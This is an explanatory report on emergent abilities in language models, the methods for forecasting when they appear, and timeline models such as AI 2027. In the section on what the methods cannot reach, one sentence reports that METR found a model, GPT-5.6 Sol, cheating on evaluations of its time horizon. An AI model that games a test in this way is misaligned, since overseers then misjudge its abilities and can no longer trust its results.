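When every model so far has scored zero, or no better than guessing, a forecaster has to rely on what researchers know about how abilities first appear.

### The 2022 claim

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". As training compute increases, scores on such an ability stay at the level of guessing and then rise steeply. The paper concluded that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted the rise.

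One example is a set of arithmetic problems, such as adding three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero as training compute grew by several orders of magnitude, then jumped at about 2 × 10²² operations, in the version with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The scores of Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters.

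Another example is Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models, trained with up to about 5 × 10²³ operations, did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected that its design or training objective caused the failure, and suggested a different kind of model. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ training operations, later beat chance without that change, so the earlier results did not reflect a permanent limit.

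Wei and colleagues recognised that scoring methods might explain some of these jumps. On six tasks, they measured the loss on the correct answers and found that it fell even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they could not tell from this at what scale the scores would begin to rise.

### How a metric can create a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the choice of metric. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words, parts of words or digits. Exact-match scoring counts an answer as correct only if every token is correct. If each token is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of getting all *n* tokens right is:

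> task success = *p*ⁿ

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Per-token accuracy | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 adds only 11 percentage points to task success, while the smaller rise from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 55. A graph of whole-answer accuracy therefore shows a long flat stretch and then a steep climb, even if per-token accuracy improves steadily.

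Small tests make the flat stretch look flatter, because a model with a low success rate often scores zero on them. If a model gets each token right half the time, researchers would need about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one correct ten-token answer.

Schaeffer and his co-authors checked this on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. With exact-match scoring, accuracy on longer answers showed the familiar jump. When they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, the models improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, they also found that even the smallest model sometimes got whole answers right. But they tested only four models, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next, so the test provides little evidence about how smooth the change is between those two.

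"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that two metrics accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities: exact match and multiple-choice grading, which gives full credit if the correct option has the highest probability and none otherwise. This concentration might partly reflect how often BIG-Bench uses those two metrics. The paper also ran a better test. The jumps disappeared when it rescored the same answers from LaMDA models with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities a model gives to the options.

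### What the metric argument leaves standing

The argument proves that steady improvement can produce a sudden jump in a score, but not that every jump arises this way. Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly leave open the possibility that language models can have emergent abilities.

People also often need the whole answer to be correct. A payment with one wrong digit in the account number is no more useful than a payment with five, so for someone who wants to automate payments, the rise from 11% to 90% is a real change. If the metric argument is right, this change is easier to predict, because a forecaster can track accuracy on single tokens and calculate when whole answers will become reliable.

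That calculation depends on how errors are distributed across answers. A model with 90% per-token accuracy makes one mistake per ten-token answer on average. If every answer contains exactly one mistake, none is fully correct, but if all the mistakes fall in a tenth of the answers, 90% are. The 35% in the table was calculated by treating errors as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not true of real models. A forecaster therefore has to measure how errors cluster as well as how common they are.

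### Thresholds in pretraining loss

Size and compute are imperfect measures of how much a model has learned. LLaMA-13B, for example, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute, because its developers trained it on more text and filtered that text better. Du, Zeng and colleagues therefore plotted scores against pretraining loss in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested checkpoints (saved copies) of each model on 12 sets of tasks. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch.

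Models with the same loss had almost the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the task sets, including trivia questions and reading comprehension, scores improved from the start as loss fell. The other four were MMLU, the similar Chinese test C-Eval, and the GSM8K word problems in English and Chinese. On these, scores stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually. A loss of 2.2 (in natural-log units) means the model gave the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 11%.

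The threshold remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct option. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this was misleading. On a question with four options, a model that gives each option 25% has a Brier score of 0.75 (lower is better). A model that gives 70% to an option chosen at random, and 10% to each of the others, averages about 1.02. The second model could therefore improve its score just by becoming less confident, so a smooth curve on a continuous metric is not always evidence of a growing ability.

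If an ability depends on loss, a scaling law can convert the threshold into a model size. With a fixed amount of training text, Du and colleagues use the formula:

> loss = *L*∞ + (*N*₀ / *N*)^*α*

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *L*∞ is the loss that would remain in an infinitely large model, and *N*₀ and *α* are constants fitted to data. Suppose *L*∞ is 1.7 and *α* is 0.3. Reaching a loss of 2.1 then takes about twice as many parameters as reaching 2.2. A small error in the threshold can thus cause a large error in the estimate of the required size.

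The value of 2.2 also applies only to this training text and tokenizer. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably with loss on only 18. On the rest, scores jumped, fell, reversed direction, varied too much or showed no trend. The pattern could also change with the experimental setup. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another that used the same training text.

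Even the loss on a task's own answers can fall without any gain in accuracy. Marín (2025), in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, found that this loss fell by 31% on MMLU mathematics questions as models grew, while accuracy stayed at about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The test used only 250 questions, and the models were older ones with up to 30 billion parameters, so they may not have reached the threshold at which accuracy starts to rise.

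### Success that depends on the random seed

Researchers usually train one model of each size. A random seed determines the model's starting values and the order of its training data, so a different seed can lead to a different result. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of seeds at each size to see how much the seed matters. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and the researchers then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

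At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly could not. The share of models that passed 20% accuracy generally rose gradually with size, as did the average score of those models. The most common result jumped when the successful group became the larger one. Exact-match scoring did not cause the split, which remained when the researchers used a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer.

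The distribution itself changed abruptly once, between two and three layers. Models with two layers did not learn to do the longer sums, but some with three did. The task therefore requires a minimum model size, but that minimum is well below the size at which most runs succeed. Someone who trained only one model at each size would probably have overestimated it.

Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues repeatedly retrained a small one instead, the version of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. Each time, they reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values and trained it on a mixture of news and MMLU questions, with 80 runs for each mixture. When 5% of the text came from MMLU, most of the models scored close to zero. At 10%, one group stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all the models scored at about chance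 or better. A version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored at about chance or better with only 10%.

This experiment mainly shows how models learn to answer in a multiple-choice format. The models that scored near zero were not giving valid answers, and many of the successful ones were only guessing. Retraining a few layers is also a limited substitute for training a large model from scratch.

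If the result generalises, a single failure is weak evidence. Suppose 10% of runs succeed at the smallest of three model sizes, 50% at the middle size and 90% at the largest. A company that trains one model of each size has a 10% chance of first seeing the ability in the smallest model, a 45% chance in the middle one and about a 40% chance in the largest. Its graph will probably show a sharp jump, but where the jump appears will depend partly on luck.

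### Sudden gains and attention patterns

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) examines what changes inside a model when an ability appears. Most language models are transformers, which contain many components called attention heads. For each token, a head gives weights to that token and the ones before it, which determine how much each contributes to the head's output. These weights form an attention pattern, which is sparse if most of the weight falls on a few tokens.

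The researchers studied five sizes of Pythia, a family of open models with checkpoints from throughout training. The models ranged from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. In one task, the model reads a string, then the same string without its last token, and has to supply that token. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned to do this, but some smaller ones never did. Larger models learned earlier on average, although the timing varied between seeds. The probability of the correct token stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints.

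At the same point, some heads changed from spreading their weight almost evenly to concentrating it on the relevant earlier tokens. To test whether this caused the gain, the researchers took the checkpoint from just before the jump and gave its heads the attention patterns from just after it. Changing only the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the gain. They found similar results on three other tasks, one of which was to continue a numbered list.

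Artificial tasks helped to show what makes a pattern hard to learn. In one of them, each output digit depended on a particular subset of the input digits. The models learned every pattern with eight input digits, but with 32 they learned almost none beyond the simplest in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers biased the models' attention towards the correct pattern in a 16-digit version, the models learned it almost at once, so finding the pattern was the main difficulty.

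Baherwani and colleagues caution that their Pythia models all had fewer than a billion parameters and that the tasks were simple. They also found that the jump came at different times for different examples of the same task, so an average over many examples would rise less abruptly. Their results support an earlier hypothesis that pretraining loss falls so smoothly because models learn a very large number of small skills, each suddenly, and the jumps average out.

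Other work also suggests that some jumps are real. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer cannot solve without a minimum number of layers, whatever the metric. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at the same point in training. A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all. According to the review, it is still unclear which sudden changes in behaviour reflect changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

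### Scale, training and calendar time

These experiments measure suddenness along different axes, and a jump along one need not be a jump along another.

| Ability appears | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| With scale | Model size and compute | Arithmetic in the GPT-3 family |
| During training | Number of steps in one training run | Repeating a string in Pythia |
| Through post-training or tools | Later training, prompts or software | Following instructions |
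| Over calendar time | All of these, plus data and design | Competition mathematics in 2024 |

Post-training is any training that follows pretraining, such as practice at following instructions. An early version of this practice hurt models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only much larger ones, so the benefit looked emergent. According to Wei and colleagues, other researchers soon produced similar behaviour in a model with 11 billion parameters. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) has a separate section on abilities that reasoning models gain from reinforcement learning and from search while answering. These gains can occur without a larger pretrained model.

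Timeline models mainly deal with calendar time, and an ability that rises steeply on a graph of scale can improve slowly over time. These graphs usually show compute on a logarithmic axis, where each step multiplies the amount. GPT-3 models learned three-digit addition at 2.3 × 10²² operations, but needed 3.1 × 10²³ for four- and five-digit addition. If compute grows fourfold a year, that increase takes almost two years.

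Changes in method can make an ability appear sooner. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while LaMDA and GPT-3 models with more than twice as many did not. Suppose an ability requires 100 times more compute than the largest current training run. If the compute used in the largest runs grows fourfold a year, developers would have enough in 3.3 years. If better methods also cut the requirement sixfold each year, the central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, they would have enough in about a year and a half.

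A new method can also cause a sudden jump in performance that forecasters could not have predicted from scale alone. In September 2024, for example, the reasoning model o1-mini scored far higher on competition mathematics than GPT-4o mini, released two months earlier. Even a forecaster who knew exactly how mathematics scores relate to pretraining loss would have needed to anticipate reasoning models to predict this jump.

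### What each account implies for predictability

| Explanation | What a forecaster could predict | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Success on whole tasks, from a finer score | How errors cluster |
| Loss threshold | When loss will reach a given value | The threshold, until some model crosses it |
| Random success | The share of training runs that succeed | Whether the next run succeeds |
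| Attention patterns | Average timing at larger sizes | The exact moment, and whether complex abilities behave the same way |

Forecasting is easiest if an ability only seems to appear suddenly because of the metric, and methods for predicting abilities in advance often look for a finer score. A loss threshold gives less warning. The first company to cross it may be surprised, but later ones can estimate when they will cross it if they can put their losses on the same scale.

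Forecasts of when the first company will have an ability can be more certain than forecasts for one particular company, because randomness in training matters less across several attempts. If each training run has a 30% chance of producing the ability, and five companies each make one independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83%. This advantage is smaller if the companies use similar data and methods, because their attempts are then less independent.

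Progress toward a broad milestone may also look smooth even if individual skills appear suddenly. Automating AI research, for example, would require many skills, which could arrive at different times. But when a project requires every skill at once, the probabilities multiply, as they do for the ten-token answer. If a project needs 20 independent skills and an AI system has a 90% chance of supplying each one, it completes the project only 12% of the time. At 99% per skill, it succeeds 82% of the time. An average benchmark score could therefore rise by only nine points while the system went from usually failing at such projects to usually completing them.

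## Predicting an ability before it shows

When every model scores zero on a task, forecasters need another measurement that already improves from model to model. Researchers have counted very rare successes, tested models on easier versions of the task, and measured how much probability a model gives to a correct solution. They then fit a trend to weaker models' results and use it to predict a stronger model's score on the original task.

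### Counting rare successes

A model that gets a question wrong a hundred times might get it right at least once in ten thousand tries. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) introduced a procedure called PassUntil, in which the model answers a question repeatedly until it has been correct once or twice. The researchers estimate the success rate from the number of tries. One question gives only a rough estimate. If the first success comes on the 8,000th try, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 1 in 2,700 to 1 in 156,000. Averaging over many questions reduces the error.

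If a model succeeds at a task once in 10,000 tries on average, a forecaster needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. The chance that all 30,000 fail is 0.9999^30,000, or about 5%. That many tries is affordable for short mathematics problems, but not for long tasks. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of one attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattack at roughly $3,000 to $5,000 for a leading model, so 30,000 attempts would cost between $90 million and $150 million.

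Lucky guesses are another problem. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing is right 0.1% of the time. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured seven weak models with 4,096 tries per problem, and the weakest was right only 0.06% of the time. A tiny success rate is evidence of an ability only if guessing would succeed much less often, or if someone checks the reasoning as well as the answer.

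Sampling also doesn't solve the problem of extrapolation. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested how far ahead they could predict the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. They used the formula:

> −ln(chance of success) = *E* + *K* / *C*^*α*

*C* is training compute, and *E*, *K* and *α* are constants the researchers fitted separately for each number of attempts. They fitted the formula to weaker versions of Pythia and predicted how the strongest would do on the GSM8K word problems. For one attempt or 100, the predictions became reliable only when the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. For 10,000 attempts, the fit needed models with about a thirtieth. With extra attempts, the researchers could see rare successes but could not predict further ahead.

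### Making the task easier

Finetuning is extra training on examples of one task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that it lets weaker models show an ability, and that more examples move the onset to even weaker ones. They described the onset with a line that is flat at first and then rises:

> score = *B* + *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0)

Here *L* is the model's pretraining loss, *B* is the score from guessing, *A* is the slope of the rise and *E* is the loss at which the rise begins. They finetuned saved copies of a model with 3 billion parameters on different numbers of examples, *D*, and estimated how the onset moves:

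> *E*(*D*) = *k* × (log *D*)^*α* + *c*

Setting *D* in the formula to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt then gives the loss at which a model should be able to do the task without finetuning.

The researchers tested this on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which tests whether models can recognize grammatical sentences. Larger open models could already do all four, but the researchers fitted the formula only to models that could not. Their central estimates of the loss at which each ability appeared were within 0.1 of the true value, but a difference of 0.1 corresponded to a doubling of model size in the worked example on loss thresholds. In some cases the method worked with models that had used a quarter of the compute at which the ability appeared, which gives one year's warning if compute grows fourfold a year.

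The method needs training examples, often at least a few hundred, and a model that succeeds after finetuning on them, because otherwise there is no onset to track. The four tests also don't show how often the method would predict an ability that never appears, since the ability eventually appeared in all of them.

Hints make a task easier without extra training. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave models part of a worked solution, either its opening or the whole text with randomly chosen words hidden. They found that scores rose smoothly with the amount of help, even among models that scored close to zero without it. More help also had much the same effect as more compute, so one formula could cover both. In its simplest form, it is:

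> log-odds of success = *a* × log₁₀(compute) + *b* × *H* + *c*

*H* is the share of the solution given to the model. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁰ operations solves 50% of problems when given the whole solution and 12% when given half. Its log-odds of success are 0 and −2, so without help they should be −4, a success rate of 1.8%. If a model trained with ten times the compute solves 27% when given half the solution, its log-odds are −1, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 1. A model trained with 10²³ operations should then have log-odds of −1 without help and solve 27% of the problems. The full formula also has a floor and a ceiling, so the score can stay flat before it rises.

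Their most detailed test used Delphi, a family of open models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. In this test, a stronger model with access to the solution influenced each token that the weaker model generated. The researchers predicted the largest model's GSM8K score, 25.9%, to within 3 points using only models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations. A standard curve fitted to the same models' unaided scores gave a prediction 13 points too low, and adding models with up to 10²² operations barely improved it.

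Across Delphi and four other model families, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The standard curve did especially badly when it was based on only two small Qwen2.5 models. It predicted that the largest model in that family would score almost 100% on the AIME, but it scored 12%. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

Predicting across a thousandfold increase in compute is impressive, since it is equivalent to five years of fourfold annual growth. But the target model used only a twenty-fifth of the compute Google used to train PaLM in 2022, so the test covered much smaller models than those at the frontier. The result also depended on training several models at each size. With one random seed per size for most of the family, the average error on Delphi rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. When the researchers used partial solutions instead of the stronger model, one kind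 of hint gave forecasts that were too low and the other gave forecasts that were too high. The average forecast was accurate partly because these errors cancelled out, which might not happen elsewhere.

Hints require correct solutions. Recent models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 wrote the solutions for the AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, but people would have to write them for a task that no AI system can do. The main results also leave out cases in which every model in a family scored zero, because van Adrichem and colleagues considered those forecasts trivial. They are trivial for a curve fitted only to zeros, but a method designed to find signs of future ability in models that score zero could wrongly predict success in these cases, so they would be an important test of it.

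### Looking for a finer signal than the score

A model that can't write a correct solution may still be good at predicting the tokens of one. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models predict each token of a solution written by an expert, usually a stronger AI model. It combines ten statistics, such as whether the expert's next token was among the model's five most likely choices, with eight ways of weighting the tokens, such as counting rare ones more heavily. This gives 80 proxy metrics, all of which require the model only to read the solution once.

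On six difficult reasoning tests, a combination of these metrics produced a ranking of 18 models that had a correlation of 0.81 with their true order. The correlation for loss on general text was 0.36. To test forecasts, the researchers used checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps of an open model, OLMo-3-7B, to predict its scores after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. On ten multiple-choice tests, the average error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a curve based on loss and 5.5 for one based on compute.

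The proxy's advantage was uneven. It gave the best forecast on only five of the ten tests. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, its forecast was off by 6.9 points, while the compute curve was almost exactly right. The forecasts covered only one model's training, and none predicted scores on the harder reasoning tests, where early warning would be most useful.

Forecasters can also use data from other developers' models, without training a family of models themselves. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) estimated general capability from public models' benchmark scores, much as the ECI does, and used those estimates to predict performance on other tasks. They registered predictions in advance and later updated the results with models released after the paper.

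This approach works best when some public model has already succeeded. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested a related two-step method on Delphi. The method first predicts how well a larger model will predict the text of the solutions, then converts that into a test score. When they fitted both steps only to small Delphi models, the method predicted scores near zero and was wrong by 16 to 24 points, because the small models all scored too low to show where the conversion curve begins to rise. Stronger public models can supply the missing data, but a company training the world's most capable model has no stronger model to use.

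### Learning from thousands of earlier results

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict how scores develop, instead of choosing a curve to fit. They trained it on 144 open training runs, each tested on 66 tasks. Given the first fifth of a new run, the network predicted the remaining scores with an average error of 1.99 points. Logistic curves had an error of 3.56 points, even with the true future loss as input. The network was also more accurate than the curves on model families and tasks absent from its training data. Its 80% forecast ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time.

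But a low average error can be misleading about emergence. Suppose a method is off by one point on 60 of the 66 tasks and misses sudden rises of 12 points on the other six. Its average error is 2 points, about the same as the network's, even though it missed every ability that appeared. Hu and colleagues did not report how often their network predicts such a rise before it begins, so their results are better evidence about ordinary improvement than about emergence.

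Forecasters can also use compute to estimate roughly how good the best models will be. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 evaluations of open models to estimate, for a given amount of pretraining compute, the score that only 2% of models exceed. They fitted these upper limits to models from one period and checked them against models from the next, usually a quarter later. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the limit was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On difficult mathematics problems the limit kept rising, which means developers were getting better results from the same pretraining compute.

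That makes the method useful for detecting changes in how developers train models. If many new models exceed the limit, the old relationship between compute and scores no longer holds. But the method can detect this only after those models exist. Zhang and colleagues also limited their tests to amounts of compute that appeared in both periods, so they did not test predictions for larger models.

### Tasks that do not improve smoothly

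The strongest evidence against predicting task scores from smaller models is the July 2025 study by Lourie and colleagues, in which performance improved predictably on only 18 of 46 tasks (39%). They sorted the other 28 tasks into five classes.

| Class | As pretraining loss falls, the score | What can go wrong in a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse | Gets worse | It predicts a gain that never comes |
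| Nonmonotonic | Changes direction | The early trend points the wrong way |
| Noisy | Improves, but erratically | The error is too large to be useful |
| Trendless | Shows no clear pattern | There is nothing to extrapolate |
| Breakthrough | Stays low, then rises along an S-curve | Early models give no sign of the rise |

When a forecaster compares models with different training data, the choice of text for measuring loss can reverse the conclusion, even if either choice is reasonable. When the researchers measured loss on ordinary web pages, models trained on one collection of text seemed to improve faster at answering questions in a conversation, but when they measured it on computer code, models trained on a different collection did.

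The 39% figure does not apply to AI abilities in general because, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out, none of the 46 tasks required a model to write out its answer. Some of the irregularity may also come from the data. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one collection of models but a clearer one in another that covered a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues say that their finding applies to current practice and that better techniques might overcome the problem.

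One possible improvement is to train the small models more carefully. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (October 2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues studied how many combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, researchers need to try before a scaling law for pretraining loss becomes visible. With four combinations at each model size, they saw no law. With 64 they saw a clear but imprecise one, and they needed 256 to get accurate predictions. Small models are harder to tune. Only 7.9% of combinations came close to the best result for models with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% for models with 134 million.

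Poor tuning may therefore explain some apparent failures of scaling. However, the experiments measured loss rather than task scores, so they don't show how many of the 28 irregular tasks would become predictable. They also showed that small errors grow when researchers extrapolate the loss, even with careful tuning.

The newer methods avoid some of these problems. Hints and proxy metrics measure something closer to the task than general loss does, and the neural network doesn't require every task to follow the same curve. (Lourie, Hu and Cho, who found the irregular patterns, also helped build the network.) But each study used its own tasks, models and baselines, so the published errors don't show which method predicts emergence best.

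### A benchmark for forecasting emergence

A fair comparison of methods would start with a fixed set of tasks on which models available at a cut-off date score no better than guessing. The organisers would hide all later results, and each method would predict whether the ability will appear within a stated range. If it predicts that the ability will appear, it would also estimate the onset and give, say, an 80% interval around it.

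The organisers need two kinds of cut-off. A compute cut-off hides larger models from the same family, so it tests whether a method can predict the effects of scale. A date cut-off hides everything released after a certain day, including models trained in new ways, which is closer to the problem timeline forecasters face. For example, with a cut-off at the end of August 2024, a forecast based on scale would probably have missed o1-mini's jump on OTIS Mock AIME the following month.

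Everyone must also agree on what counts as an onset. One rule could require both a model and the next leading model to score at least 20 points above guessing, so that a single lucky result doesn't settle the question. The threshold should be a fixed score. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) first defined the onset as half the highest score in a training run, but had to abandon that rule when an unusual result late in one run distorted it.

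The benchmark must include abilities that did not appear before the end of the hidden period. Suppose a method raises an alarm for 80% of the abilities that appear and for 20% of those that don't. If 50 of 100 abilities appear, the method gives 40 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so 80% of its alarms are right. If only five appear, it gives four correct alarms and 19 false ones, so about 17% are right. A test set made up mostly of well-known abilities that did appear would make a method look much more useful than it is.

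A score should count missed abilities and false alarms separately, because their consequences differ. A company preparing safeguards may accept several false alarms to avoid one miss, while an investor may not. The score should also reward early warning, since a warning just before the ability appears is of little use. People who design methods already know which abilities have appeared, so at least one round of testing should use models that do not exist yet.

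Several published tests contain parts of this design.

| Test | What it hid | Forecast of the onset | Cases where the ability never appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snell and colleagues | More capable models | Yes, with an interval | None among the four tasks |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Models with more compute | No, only the score | Not tested separately |
| Zhang and colleagues | Models from the next period | No, only an upper limit | Not tested separately |
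| Hu and colleagues | The last 80% of each run | No, only the score, with a range | Not tested separately |
| Van Adrichem and colleagues | Larger models in a family | No, only the score | Left out of the main results |
| Howe | New training runs | Yes, with an interval | 33 runs |

Howe's test comes closest to predicting an ability before it appears. The ability was induction, which means continuing a repeated sequence by finding where it occurred before. In 30 small models with identical settings but different random seeds, induction appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. Each model first developed an attention head that focuses on the previous token. Howe used this as a warning sign, and it came a median of 975 steps before induction. A rule based on training loss was equally good at predicting the order in which the models would gain the ability, but it typically gave only 50 steps'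 warning.

Howe then finalized the forecasting rule, including an interval 300 steps wide, and published it before training new models. The interval contained the onset in all ten runs with a wider model and in nine of ten runs with a different artificial language. To test for false alarms, Howe trained models that could not acquire induction because their training text contained no repetition or because they had too few layers. None of these models triggered a false alarm.

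The first alarm failed completely in a language designed to defeat it. The attention head was useful for another purpose in that language, so it developed even in models that could not learn induction, and the alarm went off in all ten. Howe had predicted this and prepared a second alarm, which required early signs of copying as well as the attention head. The second alarm gave no false alarms in the same ten runs, but with so few runs, a method with a true false-alarm rate of 25% would do the same about one time in 18.

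The warning time also depended on training settings. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the ability, so no fixed number of steps could predict the onset in every run. Howe found that in the median run the alarm came 84% of the way to the onset, and a rule based on this proportion succeeded in all five further runs. Under this rule, an alarm at step 10,000 means the ability should appear at about step 11,900.

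The paper is a preprint by one author, and its main experiments used models with only two layers and an ability whose mechanism researchers already understood. Its forecasts cover when an ability appears during one training run, not the year in which a company will first build a model that has it. No other test in the table includes both onset forecasts and a count of false alarms, so it is not known how well these methods would work on large models.

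### What these methods cannot reach

All of these methods start from a task that someone has already written and can score. Most also need reference solutions, training examples or related benchmarks. The methods can't predict an ability that nobody thought to test, and developers may discover such an ability only after it appears. METR, for example, discovered the extent of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating while trying to measure its time horizon. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect the shortage of suitable tests to get worse, because it is becoming harder to write problems that have verified solutions and that leading models can't already solve.

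New training methods also make abilities harder to predict. Finetuning and hints may show that a model is close to an ability, but they don't show whether developers will soon find an inexpensive way to bring it out, as they did for mathematics with reasoning models.

A forecaster can allow for this by estimating how often such changes happen. If they occur at random, once every five years on average, the chance of at least one in the next two years is about 33%. The forecast should give that much weight to the ability appearing earlier than scaling alone would suggest. The rate is hard to estimate because there have been few changes as large as the arrival of reasoning models. Past changes may also be a poor guide if AI systems begin to find new training methods themselves.

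## Turning capability into a date

Structural models calculate dates by modelling a feedback loop. Computing power and researchers' labour improve AI, which then takes over part of the research and so adds to the labour. The forecast date is when AI's ability in the model crosses a threshold the forecaster has chosen.

Most of these models measure progress in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. Suppose a milestone requires 100,000 times the effective compute of the best current model. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 12-fold a year and developers reach the required level in 4.6 years. If training compute stopped growing but algorithms kept improving at the same rate, they would need 10.5 years. If the milestone actually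 required 100 times more effective compute than assumed, the original forecast would be almost two years too early.

### From the brain to benchmarks

Cotra's biological anchors report based its threshold for training compute on the human brain and lowered it over time to allow for better algorithms. Davidson's 2023 model kept this kind of threshold but divided research into tasks that AI takes over gradually, so progress speeds up before the milestone. According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson's model originally predicted AGI in about 2040, but with newer data on compute and algorithms it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

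The AI Futures Project replaced the brain comparison with trends in what AI systems can already do, because better data on growth cannot show whether the brain is the right thing to compare AI with.

### The two methods behind AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. To support the scenario, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder". With such a system, the company could use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer.

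Their simpler method extends METR's time horizons, starting from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about ten work-years on METR's tasks, while Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. Both gave substantial weight to a faster-than-exponential curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

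| Horizon needed | Doublings | Time if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Time if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 work-months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 work-years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times higher than Jurkovic's. This delays the milestone by more than two years on the exponential curve but only eight months on the faster one. The simulation also added about four months for making the system cheap and fast enough, subtracted about one because companies have better models internally, and allowed for AI speeding up its own development.

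The other method begins with RE-Bench, the set of research engineering problems that METR also uses. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a logistic curve to the best scores on five of its seven problems, which suggested that agents would match the best people in 2026. They then estimated how much longer agents would need before they could do real work at an AI company, where tasks are longer, codebases are larger and nobody supplies a score after each attempt. Lifland's central estimates for closing these gaps add up to 42.5 months at 2024's rate of progress. Forecasters from FutureSearch gave estimates that add up to about 75 months.

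| Median date for a superhuman coder | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | August 2027 | 2027 | – |
| RE-Bench and gaps | December 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall judgement | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

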